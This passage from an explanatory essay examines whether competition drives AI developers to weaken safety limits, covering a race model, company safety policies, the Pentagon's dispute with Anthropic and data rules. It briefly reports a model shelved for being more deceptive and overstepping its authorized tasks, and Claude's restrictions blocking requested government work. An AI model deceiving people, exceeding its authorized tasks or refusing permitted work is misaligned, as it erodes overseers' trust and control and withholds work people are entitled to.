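|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.9 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
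| A 0.8, B 0.9 | 47.6% | 36% | 16% |
| Both 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Both teams would be better off if neither made the cut, but each gains by making it whatever the other does. They keep cutting until a further cut would cost as much in added danger as it gains in speed. With *n* teams, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which costs ε/*n* because the team wins one time in *n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

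*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. In the example, both teams end up at 0.5. Each then has a 25% chance of winning safely, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

| Change to the example | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| Teams mind losing less (*e* = 0.6) | 0.83 | 17% |
| Ability matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 1 | 0% |
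| Five teams instead of two | 0.2 | 80% |
| Teams know their own abilities, or everyone's | Varies | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

### Which assumptions matter

The model's pessimistic result depends heavily on there being a single prize. Several chatbot makers can make money in the same market, so coming second is much better than a disaster. In the model, a modest fall in enmity between competitors removes most of the danger.

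For competition to force developers to loosen limits, cutting safety measures must also make a team faster. Skipping months of testing plausibly would, but removing some guardrails is much less likely to. Anthropic's 2026 weapons filter, for example, needs so little extra computing power that removing it would barely speed the company up.

The model may also understate the pressure, because in it a disaster hurts the team that causes it. When Grok generated pictures that undressed women, those women suffered most of the harm, while xAI got the traffic. When the harm falls on outsiders, a company has less reason to stop, unless courts, regulators or customers penalize it.

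Other models change who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe players develop faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but only they bear the danger. A careful player can do better than a careless rival when the rival fails.

More recent work disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for both firms to hold back. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while firms that choose repeatedly can reward a rival's restraint, but only if they can see it.

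*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also distinguishes competition to be first from other reasons to hurry, including impatience for profits. A company without rivals could be impatient too, so a rushed release is not always evidence of competition.

Competition can push people towards unsafe choices in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate money, but it added to a player's own risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers conclude that unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk. Company boards may behave differently from volunteers playing for small stakes, because they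 have lawyers to advise them and reputations to protect.

Racing may also go against a developer's own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concerns artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability. It accepts that supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the example, but argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company that speeds up can therefore provoke a rival that would have held back if it had felt safe doing so.

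### Safety policies that mention rivals

OpenAI's rules allow it to change its safety requirements in response to competitors. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. In an April 2025 update to the framework, the company stated that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this line.

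OpenAI attached four conditions to the line, promising to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. The third condition is a form of the marginal-risk argument.

The fourth condition would prevent the endless cutting of the two-team example if every developer followed it, because no company could go below another. But it would still let a company loosen its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. If that developer's filter caught 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle drop from 95% to 61% and still be more protective. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but it isn't evidence that the company has loosened its safeguards.

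Anthropic went further and dropped a safety commitment on February 24, 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. One Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

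The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains why the company gave up the promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted on what it expected rivals to do, as the teams in the race model do.

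Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, where the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not committed to doing so.

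Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition for rewriting its policy, and it might have done so even without rivals. It said its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but it was unclear whether they could help someone make a weapon. It also said that no single company could achieve some of the security it would eventually need, citing a RAND report that described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

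The change also left existing guardrails in place. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other developers do, and reports that they did not cost too much to introduce. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies built similar weapons filters. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, but the timing fits its claim that competitors sometimes copy cautious practices as well as reckless ones.

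### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest case of a company losing business over its limits involves the US military, a customer with unusual power. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed to develop AI prototypes for the military. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

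Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of what followed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24, the day Anthropic published its new safety policy, he gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. In early March, Hegseth designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

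The Pentagon had good reason to worry that a model might stop working when a commander depended on it. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from performing tasks government users requested. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

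Other suppliers soon took its place. A letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), lists the eight companies whose agreements the Pentagon announced on May 1: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said it would deploy their systems for "lawful operational use", according to DW. Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News.

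It is hard to tell how much these companies gave up because, according to the letter, the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about guardrails in the contracts. If a company abandoned a restriction to win its contract, that would be good evidence that competition forces developers to loosen limits, but a company that never planned to restrict surveillance gave up nothing by signing.

The best-documented negotiation suggests that a supplier can refuse some demands and keep the customer, if OpenAI's account of it is correct. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document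 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

Anthropic's legal position remains unsettled because Hegseth acted under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely, but the request was still pending on November 20.

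Anthropic claims that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That figure comes from a company suing over its losses. It also reflects more than ordinary competition. Most customers who dislike a guardrail can only take their own business elsewhere, but Hegseth tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The San Francisco judge blocked that order.

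The dispute shows that keeping a limit can be very expensive, but also that a developer can afford it, because Anthropic kept both bans and still sells some of the most capable models on the market. According to Vincent, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael told reporters that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. But Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, and he gave no test results.

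### When restraint did not lose

Despite a highly competitive market, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

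The decision is good evidence that competition does not always override safety tests. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and the delay was short because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that oversteps its instructions is also a bad product for customers who want it to handle their email and money. It would be much harder for a developer to hold back a profitable model for a year because it endangered only people who weren't its customers.

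SpaceX's AI unit set looser limits than its competitors, yet Musk has said that it fell behind them. Grok's permissive modes attracted attention and users but also led to investigations and lawsuits, for which SpaceX has set aside part of its litigation reserve. The unit might have been further behind without those modes, and shortages of staff or good training data might explain its position better than its guardrails do.

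Falling behind may even have caused the loosening, if Virginia is right that Musk's companies removed safeguards to help a lagging product. Falling behind had the same effect on participants in the race experiment. Competition can push developers to loosen limits even when loosening them doesn't help them compete.

A handful of such cases cannot settle the argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had chosen differently. The public cases also leave out developers that shortened their testing, or resisted pressure to do so, without announcing it. Companies' explanations are unreliable too, since blaming rivals makes a company look better than saying it wanted the revenue.

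Comparing many releases would provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether developers spend less time on safety tests in the weeks after a rival's launch, and whether companies with stricter filters lose customers to similar products with looser ones. Developers have most of the records needed for this but publish few of them.

### China and the advantage of private data

The argument about training data concerns competition with a different rival, China. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI argued that the race for AI would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies lost the protection of fair use. Others who want fewer limits on training data also appeal to national security.

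The argument is strongest for public text, such as books and news articles. A Chinese developer can copy an American newspaper's website from abroad, and an American court would struggle to stop it. If only American companies had to leave that text out of training, their models might give less informed answers, and the newspaper might gain little protection.

The competition argument is much weaker for non-public data. Chinese companies cannot ordinarily read an American's chats with Claude or the internal emails of a failed startup, so a rule that keeps those records out of American models doesn't deprive American developers of anything their Chinese competitors have. The rule could still slow American developers in absolute terms if the records are useful for training agents. But collecting the records in one place also creates a target for foreign spies, a national security risk that the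 argument leaves out.

Chinese developers also face legal limits. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to use lawfully obtained data and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials enforce these rules. The success of open Chinese models shows that the competition is real, but looser data rules may not be the reason for that success, because engineering and computing power matter too.

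Critics worry that looser rules would mainly help large companies compete with small ones. Only a few companies can train on the posts of a whole social network, the computer activity of thousands of employees or the chats of a billion users, while anyone can train on a public web page. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that companies controlling essential inputs for AI models could restrict access to those inputs to protect themselves from competition.

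Such an advantage can reinforce itself. A company with 500 million users collects far more conversations than a startup with 500,000. If those conversations improve its model, the better model attracts more users, who supply more conversations. Extra conversations probably add less once a model has trained on many similar ones, which would weaken this cycle. No public measurement shows how much private data contributes to a leading model.

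Strict rules can also entrench large companies. A developer that must license every book needs money and lawyers, and few startups could afford a settlement like Anthropic's with authors. Policies that make public text easy to use but protect private records would avoid both problems better than loosening or tightening every rule.

Competition can strengthen limits on data as well as weaken them, but it seems to protect mainly the people who choose the product. Business customers can move to another provider, which gives developers a reason to offer them zero data retention. Consumers have less bargaining power, as the default training on their chats suggests, and people mentioned in somebody else's chat have none.

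### Whether shared rules solve the problem

If restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage only because its rivals don't share it, a rule that binds everyone should remove the disadvantage. In the two-team example, an enforceable requirement to keep safety at 0.9 would benefit both teams. Each would win safely 45% of the time instead of 25%, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%. Anthropic makes a similar case in its policy and recommends that outside bodies judge whether each leading developer has made an adequate argument for safety.

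Laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice, require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Publication makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its limits. But existing rules mostly don't set a minimum for how strict those limits must be, so companies can still compete by writing weaker ones.

In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors could help companies check whether competitors are following a shared rule, which is the hardest part of maintaining one.

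In the example, a team that secretly cut its safety level from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise its chance of winning safely by 2.6 percentage points. If inspectors caught the cut one time in ten, the penalty would have to be worth more than 26 points to deter it, which is over half of the team's original 45% chance. A fine of a few million dollars would be far too small to deter a company competing for a market worth hundreds of billions. Better inspection would allow much smaller penalties.

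A rule also has to cover the competitors that matter. American law can be enforced against a foreign company that sells a chatbot in the United States, but much less easily against one that publishes open weights from abroad. If careful companies obeyed the rule while an equally capable outsider ignored it, they would again face the situation Anthropic describes. A national rule is easier to defend for harms such as fake sexual images, because each platform that complies protects people even if platforms elsewhere do not.

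Companies that agree among themselves on limits may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to delay or limit their products. A legal requirement is safer for them than a private deal, and it gives the public some say in which limits the industry adopts.

Shared rules can also spread mistakes. When one company's filter refuses too many harmless requests, as an early version of Anthropic's did, users can switch to another company. If a law had required every developer to use that filter, switching would not have helped. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting a maximum rate of dangerous answers and letting companies compete to refuse the fewest harmless requests.

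The US government also has conflicting interests as an enforcer, because it would have to hold companies to their limits while the Pentagon, one of their largest potential customers, insists on contracts that permit any lawful use.
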